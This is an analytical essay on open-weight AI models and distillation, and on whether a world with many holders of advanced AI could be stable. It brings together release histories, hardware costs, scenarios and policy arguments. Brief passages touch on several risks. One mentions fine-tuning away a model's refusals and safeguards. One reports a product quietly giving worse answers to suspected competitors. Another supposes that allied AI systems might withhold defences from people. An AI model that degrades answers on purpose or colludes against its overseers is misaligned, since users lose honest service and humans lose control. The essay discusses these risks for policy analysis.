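# A world of open-weight models and widespread distillation: would many holders of advanced AI be a stable outcome?

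## Open weights, distillation and what "stable" would mean

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and they determine how the model responds to an input. Anyone with the weights and powerful enough hardware can run, study and change the model without the developer's permission. Since 2023 a growing number of companies have published strong models this way, and the best open-weight models now come from China. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average. If that continues, a great many people and organizations will have advanced AI, and no single company or government will be able to control it. People disagree sharply about whether such a world could be stable, partly because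 they mean different things by "stable".

### What a developer publishes, and what it gives up

Openness comes in degrees. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey to which more than 100 experts contributed, sets out roughly this scale.

| What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|
| Nothing; the developer keeps the model to itself | Flamingo (Google) |
| Use through an app or website | Midjourney v7 |
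| Use from their own software, through an interface called an API | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| The same, plus the option to fine-tune the model, meaning to train it a little further on examples of their own | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| The weights | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 |
| Weights, training data and code, with limits on use | BLOOM (BigScience) |
| Weights, training data and code, without limits | OLMo (Ai2) |

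People often use "open source" too loosely, for any model with downloadable weights. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a lecture by one of the builders of OLMo, reserves the term for models released with their training data and code, so that others can replicate them. Most well-known releases don't include both. Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, consistently uses "open weight" in its own materials, as the programmer Simon Willison noticed. Willison (2026) also points out a restriction in the licence of its Kimi K3 model. A business that sells access to models and takes in more than $20 million over twelve months needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially.

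Such terms work only if they are enforced. Meta's licence forbade military use, but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's models anyway. Lambert says that much of this licensing has never been tested in court.

Open weights appeal to users because they offer control. Users can keep confidential data on their own machines, adapt the model to a specialised job, and continue running it after its maker stops supporting it. *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* (2026) notes that when Anthropic retired two Claude models, every application that relied on them had to move to another model or break. But users of open weights still cannot inspect the training data, so they cannot check it for bias or copyright problems.

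Once the weights are public, the developer cannot recall the model. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete a file, and Bengio and colleagues think this deters many casual misusers, but anyone with a copy can keep it or post it elsewhere. On 27 July 2026, the day Moonshot had set for releasing K3's weights, Willison found seven providers already offering the model through the marketplace OpenRouter. The developer also cannot monitor use, since people run the model on hardware it has no access to, and it has no account to suspend if somebody uses the model for fraud. The operator of a closed model can fix a flaw for all users at once, but people who have downloaded weights may never install the corrected version. They can also remove the safeguards, for instance by fine-tuning the model until it stops refusing harmful requests.

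Developers therefore have to take precautions before they release a model's weights. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot had removed hacking material from the model's training data before releasing the weights. There is some reason to think this is the right stage to intervene. According to Bengio and colleagues, removing harmful examples from the training data can be ten times as effective against hostile fine-tuning as defences that developers add afterwards, though it may also remove some useful abilities.

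### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A developer sends the teacher a large number of questions and tasks, stores the answers, often with the working, and trains the student to produce similar ones. This requires only a paid account, not the teacher's weights. Companies routinely distil their own models to get small, cheap versions of large, expensive ones. The practice is disputed when the teacher belongs to a competitor. According to the AI vendor Miraflow, Anthropic accused Moonshot in February 2026 of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to generate millions of conversations with Claude as training material, and made similar charges against the Chinese developers DeepSeek and MiniMax. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, expresses sympathy for the open-weight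 labs and finds it hard to take the label "distillation attackers" seriously. How much ability passes from teacher to student is a hard empirical question. Distillation matters to a world of many holders because a company that keeps its weights private can still help others catch up by selling its model's answers.

### From LLaMA to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Lambert's timeline of important open-weight models begins with Meta's LLaMA in February 2023. The early models were far behind closed ones. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, built a composite score that sets the best result of each era at 100. Llama 2, released in July 2023, scored 39.9, while OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7. By December 2024 the scores were much closer, with DeepSeek's V3 at 94.1 and OpenAI's GPT-4o at 95.5.

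A month later DeepSeek published R1, a model that works through intermediate steps before it answers. It performed comparably to OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks, and *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that the gap between open and closed models was smallest around then. Many more open models followed in 2025, including, in August, OpenAI's first open-weight models since GPT-2 in 2019. Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, still described open models as being in "perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models kept becoming capable of more valuable tasks.

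Chinese laboratories led in open-weight models in 2026. Zhipu AI released GLM-5, trained entirely on Huawei chips, in February. It followed with GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 in August. Between those two releases, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which has about 3 trillion weights. The largest earlier Chinese models had 1.6 trillion, according to Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*. K3 scored close to Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on popular benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*.

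Kimi K3.1 Pro followed on 23 October, and its weights were public by early November. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with substantially more compute (processing power) used for post-training, the later training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant or agent. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, the model scored 65.7%, compared with 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5.

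### Many powers or one

A world is multipolar if it has several independent holders of power and none can dictate to the rest. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the opposite a singleton, which he defines in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and controls the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

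The concept of a singleton covers more than world government. A singleton could be a global dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. Bostrom also counts a self-enforcing moral code, whose followers favour one another until rejecting it is no longer an advantage. A singleton could be very diverse internally, as a liberal state is, so the existence of many different people and AIs does not by itself make a world multipolar.

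Multipolarity does not require open weights, since a handful of closed laboratories in real competition would be enough. In the interview *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026), the technologist Ramez Naam says that competition among closed developers already carries far less risk of monopoly than a single laboratory would, and that open weights reduce the risk further. Advocates of open models often compare open weights with rule by one company, when the more likely alternative may be four or five companies.

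### Equilibrium and recovery from shocks

An equilibrium is a state in which no actor gains by changing its own behaviour alone. This does not guarantee dynamic stability, which means that the arrangement would return after a shock. In an ordinary bank, for example, each depositor leaves the money in because withdrawing it alone would only forfeit interest, so this is an equilibrium. If a few customers take out their savings to buy a house, the others still have no reason to withdraw. But if a rumour sends a thousand of them to the counter, everyone else does better to join the queue while there is still cash, and the bank may fail even if the rumour was false.

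Lewis Fry Richardson worked out a version of this for arms races in the 1930s. Krzyżanowska-Skowronek (2020), in *Stabilność systemu międzynarodowego*, a review of theories of international stability, credits Richardson with first formulating the concept of stability for the social sciences. Let *x* and *y* be the armaments of two hostile states. Then

*dx/dt = ky − αx + g*

*dy/dt = lx − βy + h*

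Each state arms faster the more arms its rival has (*k* and *l*) and slower the more arms it already has to pay for (*α* and *β*). The constants *g* and *h* stand for grievance, or for goodwill if they are negative. At the balance point, both rates are zero. The states return to that point after a disturbance only if restraint outweighs reaction, meaning that *αβ* is greater than *kl*.

Two identical rivals with *α* = 2 show the difference. If *k* = 1 and *g* = 1, they balance at *x* = *y* = 1. If both rise to 1.1, each rate of change becomes 1.1 − 2.2 + 1 = −0.1, so they drift back down. If *k* = 3 and *g* = −1, they balance at the same level, but the same rise gives 3.3 − 2.2 − 1 = +0.1, and an arms race begins. Before the rise, an observer who looked only at the arsenals could not have told the two cases apart. Similarly, a few calm years among rival AI developers would be weak evidence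 about how they would behave if one suddenly pulled ahead.

The supply of open models has been through one small shock. In April 2026 Meta, the company most associated with open weights, launched its Muse Spark model as a closed product. *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* notes that five other large laboratories already had competitive open models by then, so the supply held up. By October Lambert's lecture even listed a Muse Spark Open. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants open releases to last, but only one supplier in six had left. The supply would face a severe test if Beijing stopped Chinese companies from publishing weights.

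### Persistence, plurality and tolerability

Scholars of international relations have long debated whether a world with many powers is stable. Krzyżanowska-Skowronek found that theorists working on the same problems often reached different or even opposite conclusions, in part because they started from different assumptions. A definition of stability can also combine several conditions. *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* (Deutsch and Singer, 1964) defined a stable system as one likely to keep its essential characteristics, with no nation dominant, most members surviving and no large-scale war. With AI, some of these conditions can hold while others fail, so it is better to keep three of them separate.

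*Persistence* means that strong open models keep appearing. Published weights last indefinitely, but a model from 2023 is no counterweight to one from 2026. *Plurality* means that no actor gains a decisive lead, including through models that laboratories have built but not released. *Tolerability* means that the harms stay bounded. This is the vaguest of the three, since people differ on how much harm is too much, and it can fail gradually. Bengio and colleagues warn that each new release may add an acceptable amount of risk while the total grows large.

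Persistence and plurality could hold without tolerability. Firefox's developers publish the code of a security fix some time before users receive the update. An October 2026 report on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page describes how GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working one-click attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. If criminals did this every month to all sorts of software, using the newest open model, they would do steady harm. Strong open models would still be coming out and no one would be dominant, so that world would still count as stable by the standards of persistence and plurality.

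Other combinations are just as possible. Open models could keep arriving a few months late while one laboratory used AI to speed up its own AI research and got too far ahead for the others to catch up, which would be persistence without plurality. If all open releases stopped, several closed laboratories might still keep each other in check. And a benevolent singleton would be tolerable without plurality, although Bostrom concedes that if a singleton goes bad, so does the whole civilisation.

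There are three main views on a world with many holders of advanced AI. Some, including Naam, think it would be safer, because they see concentrated power as the greatest risk and believe broad access lets defenders protect themselves. Others think it would be too dangerous. Mowshowitz (2026) warns in *AI #197* that some new AI capabilities could have terrifying consequences, especially if American companies' closed models did not have a large lead. Still others think it would not last. Bostrom considers an eventual singleton more likely than not, and points out that an agency with a decisive lead in AI could use that lead to stop everyone else from catching up.

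## What such a world would look like

The world these groups disagree about already exists in outline. At the end of 2026, a few closed developers have the most capable models, and several open-weight developers are some months behind. Other people modify the open models, cloud companies host them, and some users run them on their own machines. If open releases continue, these five kinds of holder will probably remain while their models get stronger.

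### Who can do what

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell access to their best models but keep the weights, so they can watch for misuse, suspend accounts and hold back a model that worries them. Anthropic, for example, declined to release Mythos publicly because it feared that attackers would use it to find and exploit software flaws, according to *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, an overview by the software analyst firm RedMonk. But a closed developer cannot keep others from reaching the same level later. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was at the level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. That comparison covers only public models, so the closed labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

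Open-weight developers include Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) in China, and Amazon, Nvidia and Thinking Machines in the United States. They choose the training data and decide which models to publish and when. According to RedMonk, Chinese companies typically publish the weights 10 to 14 days after a model's launch, while American companies often take a hundred days or more, if they publish at all. Until the weights are published, the developer can still add safeguards or decide not to release them. Afterwards it has little more control over the model than anyone else.

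Once the weights are public, other people produce thousands of altered versions, some of them smaller. DeepSeek's V4 Flash was too big for a laptop when it came out in April 2026, but *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) describes an 81 GB compressed copy, published by a programmer known as antirez, that fits. Other alterations add a skill. A commenter on *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models…* (2025), an essay about forecasts that leave out open models, mentions DeepScaleR, a tiny model with 1.8 billion weights. About $4,500 of extra training made it competitive with frontier models at high-school maths, though it was still terrible at everything else. Alteration can therefore improve one ability or remove a model's refusals for little money, but it doesn't turn an old model into a frontier one.

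Hosts rent out the hardware. CoreWeave, an American cloud company, runs Moonshot's Kimi K3 for customers who upload the weights. A host knows who is paying and can cut a customer off, so hosts are probably the best remaining place to catch misuse. However, because customers supply the weights, a host may unknowingly run an altered version. And if one host refuses a customer, another may accept.

Private users answer to nobody. What limits them is hardware.

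### From a data centre to a laptop

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. Moonshot stores most of them at about four bits, or half a byte, each, which comes to 1.4 TB. With overheads, the download is 1.56 TB, according to Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026), a guide from another cloud company. K3 is a "mixture of experts", which means that much of the model is divided into separate blocks, called experts, and each token (a word or part of a word) passes through only a few of them. For each token, K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts and about 104 billion of its weights. This saves a lot of computation but no memory, because all 2.8 trillion weights have to be loaded in case the next token needs other experts.

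vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), by the makers of a popular program for running models, reports that K3 barely fits on a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips. With B200 chips it needs at least sixteen. Hyperstack managed with 32 older H100 chips across four machines. The model was ready eleven minutes after launch and cost $64 an hour, on spare capacity that the host could take back. That is about $46,000 for thirty days of continuous use. A medium-sized company or a well-funded criminal group could pay that, and a hobbyist could pay for an evening.

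The largest open models are also getting harder to run. K3's predecessor, Kimi K2.6, needed about 640 GB of memory, according to vLLM's *Kimi K2.6* instructions. K3's weights take up more than twice that.

A home computer has far less than either. Apple's most expensive MacBook Pro has been limited to 128 GB of memory for three generations of chips. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* picks the best open model that would run on such a laptop at five tokens a second or faster on each of five dates between May 2024 and May 2026. The best model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, rose from 10 to 47. The article calls this a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months, which takes the index too literally, since a model that scores 40 isn't twice as intelligent as one that scores 20. The scores also belong to the full-size versions, and compressed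 copies lose a few points. Even so, this is a very large improvement on nearly unchanged hardware.

Some of the new models don't need an expensive laptop. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B scored 46, one point below the winner, and takes up only 15 GB when compressed. In November 2026, Thinking Machines released Inkling 2 Mini, which has 26 billion weights and runs on a Mac with 32 GB of memory (Faisal, 2026, *Thinking Machines Ships Inkling 2 Mini*). The larger Inkling 2 Small has 594 billion weights and needs data-centre hardware.

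A model can also run, though slowly, on a machine with too little memory to hold it. *Colibrì proof-of-concept gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a program that runs a 1.5 TB model with only 25 GB of memory by keeping most of the model on disk.

These limits matter for control because, as long as a model needs a rack of data-centre chips, most people who want their own copy have to rent the machines, and the host can find out who they are. Once a model of similar ability fits on a laptop, people can run it without going through a host.

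### One ability over eleven months

In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a single top gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 5090 at under $2,500, could run models as good as the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch's data also show one ability spreading from a closed model to very small open ones. In September 2024 OpenAI's closed model o1-mini, at its high setting, scored 62% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. That was eight points above the best earlier closed model in Epoch's data.

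| Date | Model | Weights | Score | Days after o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | o1-mini (closed) | not public | 62% | 0 |
| 22 January 2025 | DeepSeek R1, distilled into Qwen 32B | 33 billion | 62% | 132 |
| 28 May 2025 | Updated DeepSeek R1, distilled into Qwen3 8B | 8 billion | 61% | 258 |
| 4 August 2025 | Tencent's Hunyuan 4B | 4 billion | 61% | 326 |

In this case the big open model and the small one came out almost together. DeepSeek published the full R1 in January 2025, 130 days behind the closed models by Raschka's measure. It also distilled R1 into a much smaller model from its competitor Alibaba. A little over six months later, a model an eighth the size of that smaller one got nearly the same score.

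People can remove a model's safeguards at any time after its weights are released, and they don't have to tell anyone.

A more recent sequence began when Claude Fable 5.1 came out at the start of September 2026. On 4 November, 64 days later, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Fable 5.1 on Raschka's chosen index. Anyone who could rent enough chips could then start to train the refusals out of Kimi, although it would still lack the hacking material that Moonshot had left out of the training data. If Epoch's interval of 6 to 12 months still holds, an equally good model will run on a gaming card sometime between March and September 2027.

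I would expect the later end of that range, or beyond it, for the abilities that matter most.

Epoch AI warned that developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular tests, so the lag in real use may be longer. Long tasks are a further problem for home computers. According to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*, recent MacBooks slow down by 30 to 50% once the context passes about 10,000 tokens, and an agent that works for hours can use far more. The gap between closed and open models also varies by ability. Epoch puts it at 6 to 7 months for hacking, compared with about 4 months in general.

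### How much people already use open models

According to a report cited by RedMonk, Chinese open-weight models' share of business usage on the marketplace OpenRouter, measured in tokens, rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% by around August 2026. In July, Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* reported that the five most used models on OpenRouter were all Chinese and open-weight, and came from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai.

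These figures overstate how far open models have spread through the economy. OpenRouter's users are comparing prices, and its statistics leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Token counts are also a poor measure of value, because businesses give bulk work to cheap models. Mozilla's chief technology officer told Axios that cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less for routine tasks. Closed developers still earn a great deal. SemiAnalysis put Anthropic's annualised revenue at more than $65 billion in August 2026.

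Open models can do more useful work now than they could in 2025. SemiAnalysis says that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic rich. One investor told Axios that open models would eventually handle 95% of companies' queries, with the other 5% going to OpenAI or Anthropic. In that case the closed developers would still have the best models, but most AI use would be outside their control.

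### Borrowing in both directions

American companies accuse Chinese rivals of copying their models through distillation. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, argues that this account is incomplete because prominent American developers now build products on top of Chinese open models. The investor Saurabh Gupta writes in *AI's Three-Body Problem* (2026) that many leading AI application companies are also making more use of open-weight models to cut costs and gain control.

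The borrowing extends to the design of the models. Part of K3's mixture-of-experts design comes from LatentMoE, a method Nvidia introduced, which Moonshot scaled up to 896 experts. Moonshot in turn published FlashKDA, code that speeds up K3. The vLLM team adapted it to more kinds of chip, and an independent programmer, Shikhar Mishra, made it faster on H100s. Within a day the vLLM team had tested Mishra's improvements and started building them into its software. Nvidia has also published its own compressed version of Kimi K2.6.

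American companies are also releasing more open models. Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, made its debut in July 2026 with Inkling, an open-weight model that customers can adapt to their needs. Gupta considers Inkling and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 highly capable but not quite at the frontier, and expects American open models to win many users. But by Raschka's figures, Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model in December 2026, was still about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro.

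### Why people call it chaotic

Gupta uses the word in roughly its mathematical sense. Two bodies orbiting each other follow a predictable path, but with a third body, a small nudge can change the course of all three. Gupta's three bodies are the closed labs, the open models and the application companies, and none of them can determine where the system settles.

People who worry about the safety of open-weight models are usually concerned that nobody can step in when something goes wrong. Developers can't recall released weights, so a dangerous ability that testers missed stays in every copy. Nobody can see how people use the model as a whole, either. If an attacker splits a hacking campaign into fifty harmless-looking requests, a closed provider might notice the pattern in its logs, but no provider sees the requests when the attacker runs the model on their own computer.

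Attackers are also hard to identify. A closed provider can often connect an output to an account and a payment. If the attacker used a private copy of a model, investigators have only the traces that the attack leaves, and the attacker can route it through other people's computers. This could be dangerous between hostile states, since a government may retaliate against the wrong country.

Safeguards are uneven, too, and the weakest ones matter most. If nine developers make their models very hard to misuse and a tenth does not, an attacker will use the tenth developer's model, provided it is capable enough. The safeguards on the other nine models still help if those models are much more capable, because the attacker then has to use a weaker one.

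Finally, a pause on altering and using the models that are already public would need the consent of everyone who has a copy. A pause on training new giant models might still be possible among a dozen or so companies and their governments. The commenter who described DeepScaleR pointed out that a giant training run requires a large building full of expensive chips, which governments could find if they cared enough. A $4,500 fine-tuning job by a random researcher is much harder to police.

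### Four variants

"Many holders" can describe quite different worlds, and a pause would be much easier in some of them than in others.

| Variant | Who has the strongest models | Who would have to agree to a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Two national blocs | A group of companies in the US and another in China | Two governments |
| Closed oligopoly with an open fringe | About five companies, with open models months behind | Those companies, and the larger open developers before long |
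| Many near-equal developers | Dozens of companies in many countries | Most of them |
| Full commons | Everyone, because the best models are public | Practically everyone |

Late 2026 is closest to the closed oligopoly with an open fringe, though the fringe is large and mostly Chinese. In late July, the White House floated a ban on American companies using Chinese models, a step towards two blocs. But the blocs would not be fully separate as long as either side published weights, because the other side could download them. A world of many near-equal developers would need the gap to shrink from months to almost nothing. A full commons would also require that nobody kept a better model in reserve.

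### How published scenarios treat it

*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, covers several of these variants. It sets out five scenarios, each with two endings, and sorts them by whether progress is fast or gradual and whether development is centralised or decentralised.

The "Plateau" scenario leads to two very different decentralised worlds. In "A bright winter", a huge training run in 2027 disappoints and investment collapses. Open models keep prices low, large companies have time to strengthen their defences against a rise in cybercrime, and by 2029 AI is a cheap everyday tool. In "Decentralised mayhem", the same training run succeeds, and four months later an open-weight company, OmniAI, matches the result. OmniAI withholds the software that turns the model into a reliable agent and adds safeguards meant to survive hostile fine-tuning. Volunteers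 soon write their own agent software, and by December 2027 a research collective has broken the safeguards without degrading the model.

Ransomware then hits retailers, logistics networks and local governments. American authorities shut down thousands of infected servers, which itself causes billions in damage. The US, the EU and China ban the open publication of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, but the old weights are still in circulation. Small companies end up paying closed developers for protection. The scenario is fictional and proves nothing about how likely such events are, but it is useful for showing which steps have to go wrong: the safeguards fail, few people act on OmniAI's warnings, and governments cooperate only after the damage is done.

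Both endings start from a world where AI progress has slowed, which has not happened. Open models spread in 2026 while frontier models were improving quickly, so defenders have had less time to adapt than in "A bright winter".

"Big AI" is the think tank's version of a closed oligopoly. Five American companies dominate, and OmniAI gives in to its investors, keeping its best models closed and openly releasing only smaller or older ones. Meta did something similar in 2026, launching Muse Spark as a closed model and then releasing the much smaller Muse Glimmer openly. In one of the scenario's two endings, slightly weaker open models give dissatisfied customers an alternative. In the other, American restrictions have sidelined most open models, and the companies can pressure Europe by threatening to leave. However, the scenario wrongly has Chinese companies more than a year behind by early 2027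 because they lack chips.

Other well-known scenarios hardly mention open models. *It Is Untenable* criticizes "AI 2027" for this. That detailed forecast, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes one American and one Chinese developer racing towards superintelligence, and it uses the term "open source" once, in passing. In the forecast, a closed model in February 2028 can plan the creation of an organism that would probably destroy the biosphere. If open models trail by a year, as the essay assumes, almost anyone could obtain such a plan by February 2029, but the forecast never mentions this.

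Kokotajlo replied in the comments, stressing that he was not confident. He thought that a minor lab might well release an open equivalent of a 2027 model in 2028, but that by then many superintelligent systems would be helping the government. With their help, the government would probably discover any terrorists who used the open model, and would know how to limit the damage from any it missed. He also doubted that many groups wanted to build a deadly virus and lacked only the knowledge. He said he would be a lot more concerned if someone could show him ten such groups. Asked why the forecast included none of this, he said that space was limited, and that in its darker ending the leading developer would realistically launch first strikes on any rivals that posed a real threat.

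His answer depends on how much the leading developer's systems can improve before the open models arrive. With a lag of four months instead of a year, the dangerous ability in the forecast would become public in June 2028. The leading developer's systems would have to be good enough to protect everyone else by then.

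## The case that many holders are safer than few

Kokotajlo's reply leaves everyone relying on the leading developer to build good defences and share them. Naam (2026), in *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, would rather not trust anyone that far. He contrasts two safe futures. In the "Singleton" future, trustworthy people happen to build superintelligence first, and everyone's safety depends on how well they designed it. In the "Plural" future, almost everyone has powerful AI, and people are safe because they can defend themselves and check one another. Naam expects accidents and malicious use in the plural future, and compares it to democracy, which is also messy and imperfect.

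Others reached similar conclusions in 2026, though they want to spread different things. Vitalik Buterin mainly wants to spread defensive tools and sympathises with open-weight developers. Andy Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, rejects "openness at all costs" and proposes a research commons, where scientists from many institutions would share frontier-scale computers and models. In Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), more than 200 companies asked American policymakers not to restrict open models prematurely. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued for many AIs in the Cheeky Pint podcast interview *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (2026).

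### Power in a few hands

The argument that Naam cares about most is about tyranny. It has three premises:

1. Whoever controls the most capable AI will have great power over everyone else.
2. People with unchecked power are likely to abuse it, or to hand it on to someone who will.
3. If many people have the models, no one will have that much power.

Naam supports the second premise with history, including his own family's. He was born in Egypt under a dictatorship and moved to the United States at age three. His father discovered how much the Egyptian government had lied only after reading uncensored books in America. Naam agrees with the AI researcher Sébastien Krier that people from totalitarian countries tend to fear concentrated power more than dispersed power. He also points out that concentrated power caused some of the worst catastrophes of the last century, whereas no runaway AI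 has yet destroyed a society.

Konwinski's smaller and more recent example is a policy Anthropic adopted in mid-2026, under which its product could silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing AI systems. Researchers complained and Anthropic backed down. It bothers Konwinski that Anthropic assumed the decision was its own to make, though he doesn't think the people running the leading laboratories are villains.

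A single holder of advanced AI might have to do far worse things to remain the only one. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reports that Altman told OpenAI's staff in October about three proposals the industry has discussed for developing AI safely. In one of them, a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips that AI runs on. It is hard to see who could restrain a company able to do that.

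The third premise is the weakest, because weights are useless without computers. The researcher Carl Shulman explained why having more computers matters in *Carl Shulman on Dwarkesh Podcast June 2023*. If an AI can replace a human worker, someone with twice as many computers can run two of them and give them different jobs. They can gain even more by using some of the extra computers to train a larger model.

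Moonshot gave universities and companies the same model, Kimi K3, but the number of copies each can run depends on how many chips it has. A university with one server of eight B300 chips can run one copy, while a company with 80,000 of the chips can run 10,000 and set them all to work on hacking, lobbying or AI research.

Konwinski concedes that training a new frontier model costs billions of dollars and that even a well-funded commons could not match the largest laboratories' budgets. He hopes scarcity will lead the commons' researchers to methods the laboratories have overlooked.

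Buterin has a related worry about how leads grow. As he explained in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, the ratio between two AI powers stays the same if both grow exponentially, but increases if growth is faster than exponential. Suppose one developer starts at 1.1 and another at 1.0. If both double every year, the leader is still 10% ahead after ten years. Now suppose that better AI speeds up its own improvement, so that *dx/dt = x²*. The solution is

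*x(t) = x₀ / (1 − x₀t)*

After 0.9 units of time, the leader is at 110 and the follower is at 10, so a 10% lead has become an elevenfold one. Nobody knows whether AI research will behave like this, but if it does, a model a few months old will do little to counter the newest one.

The best reply is that a multipolar world requires only that nobody can dictate to the rest, not that everyone is equal. Several companies and governments already own a lot of chips, and open weights give the second-largest or tenth-largest owner a strong model without the cost of training one. The letter's signatories also want policymakers to expand startups' and researchers' access to compute. The third premise therefore holds in a weaker form. Open weights make it hard for a company to shut everyone else out, but they offer little protection against someone who owns most of the world's chips. They may also help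 the subjects of a dictatorship less than Naam would like, since the state can download the same weights and has more computers.

### Whether many systems fail separately

Altman has a different reason for wanting many AIs. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: OpenAI's 'Trillion AIs' Future* that Altman would rather add a trillion slightly superhuman AIs to society than one AI with an IQ of a trillion. He thinks society is robust, for all its flaws, because many people keep each other in check and work together. He used to worry that AI would lead to one centralised mind, but now thinks teams of agents are a more promising direction. Naam similarly wants developers to use their AIs to check each other's. Microsoft and the other signatories warn that a few closed models would be single points of failure.

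Suppose each AI system has a 10% chance of having a serious hidden flaw. If the world relies on one system, there is a 1 in 10 chance that the flaw affects everyone. If it relies on five systems whose flaws are independent, the chance that all five have the flaw is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000.

The safety of having many holders depends heavily on their systems failing independently. Suppose each of five systems has a 10% chance of having a flaw, and half of that risk comes from a source they all share. The chance that all five fail together is then about 5%, which is still half the risk of relying on a single system.

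There are good reasons to doubt that today's models are independent. Many developers have distilled the same few closed models, and student models can pick up a teacher's traits along with its abilities. The thousands of altered versions of a popular open model all start from the same weights. Altman's trillion AIs could all be copies of one OpenAI model running in OpenAI's data centres. OpenAI would then be the only holder, so his argument doesn't by itself support open weights, or even competition.

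Similar systems might also cooperate against people. A critic in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* points out that Buterin relies on defensive technologies that AIs themselves would have to produce. If all the best AIs were allied, they could choose not to produce whichever defence would stop them.

People who favour many systems can answer that users should deliberately choose unrelated models to check each other. A bank that runs its software on one company's model can use another company's model, trained on different data, to look for mistakes. If four systems share a flaw, a fifth without it may catch it. Open weights make such checking more reliable, since nobody can withdraw a model that the bank has downloaded. But somebody has to know which models are related, and developers often don't reveal what they trained on.

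Having more systems also makes it more likely that at least one is flawed. If a single system has a 10% chance of having the flaw, the chance that at least one of five independent systems has it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The added risk is worth taking if the other systems can contain a flawed one. In a comment on Naam's essay, Rod Deyo doubts that diversity is good in itself, and asks people to imagine a world with a diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

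Altman also thinks safety takes more than having many holders. He told Collison, the podcast's host, that isolating powerful models works up to a point and that monitoring their internal activity works somewhat beyond that. In his view, people eventually need to be confident that the models want humans to stay in control.

### Finding and fixing mistakes

Konwinski describes safety as error correction. He argues that medicine, aviation and engineering became safer because talented people could openly challenge assumptions and discover mistakes. He complains that universities, which produced many of the breakthroughs behind modern AI, now have essentially no access to the best systems. The letter's signatories add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect.

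This argument works only if outsiders find flaws that the developer missed, need the weights to find them, and can get their corrections to the people who use the model. Few people would dispute that outsiders find flaws. Whether they need the weights depends on the work. Researchers usually need them to trace how a model represents an idea internally or to test whether its safeguards survive fine-tuning, but they need only an account to test whether clever wording can get past the safeguards. A closed developer could also give selected researchers deeper access without releasing the weights to everybody. This would be a problem for Konwinski, because the developer would be choosing its own critics.

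Correcting faults is the bigger problem. When investigators find a faulty part in an aircraft, regulators can ground every plane of that type until the airlines replace it. Nobody can withdraw every copy of an open model, as the signatories themselves admit. They compare open models to open-source software, but while a programmer can find and rewrite a faulty line of code, no one can yet pick out which of 2.8 trillion numbers make a model lie.

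In practice, developers make most corrections in the next model, so research on open models helps future models much more than those already in circulation. The research is still valuable, because closed developers can also use what it finds.

### Countries without a frontier laboratory

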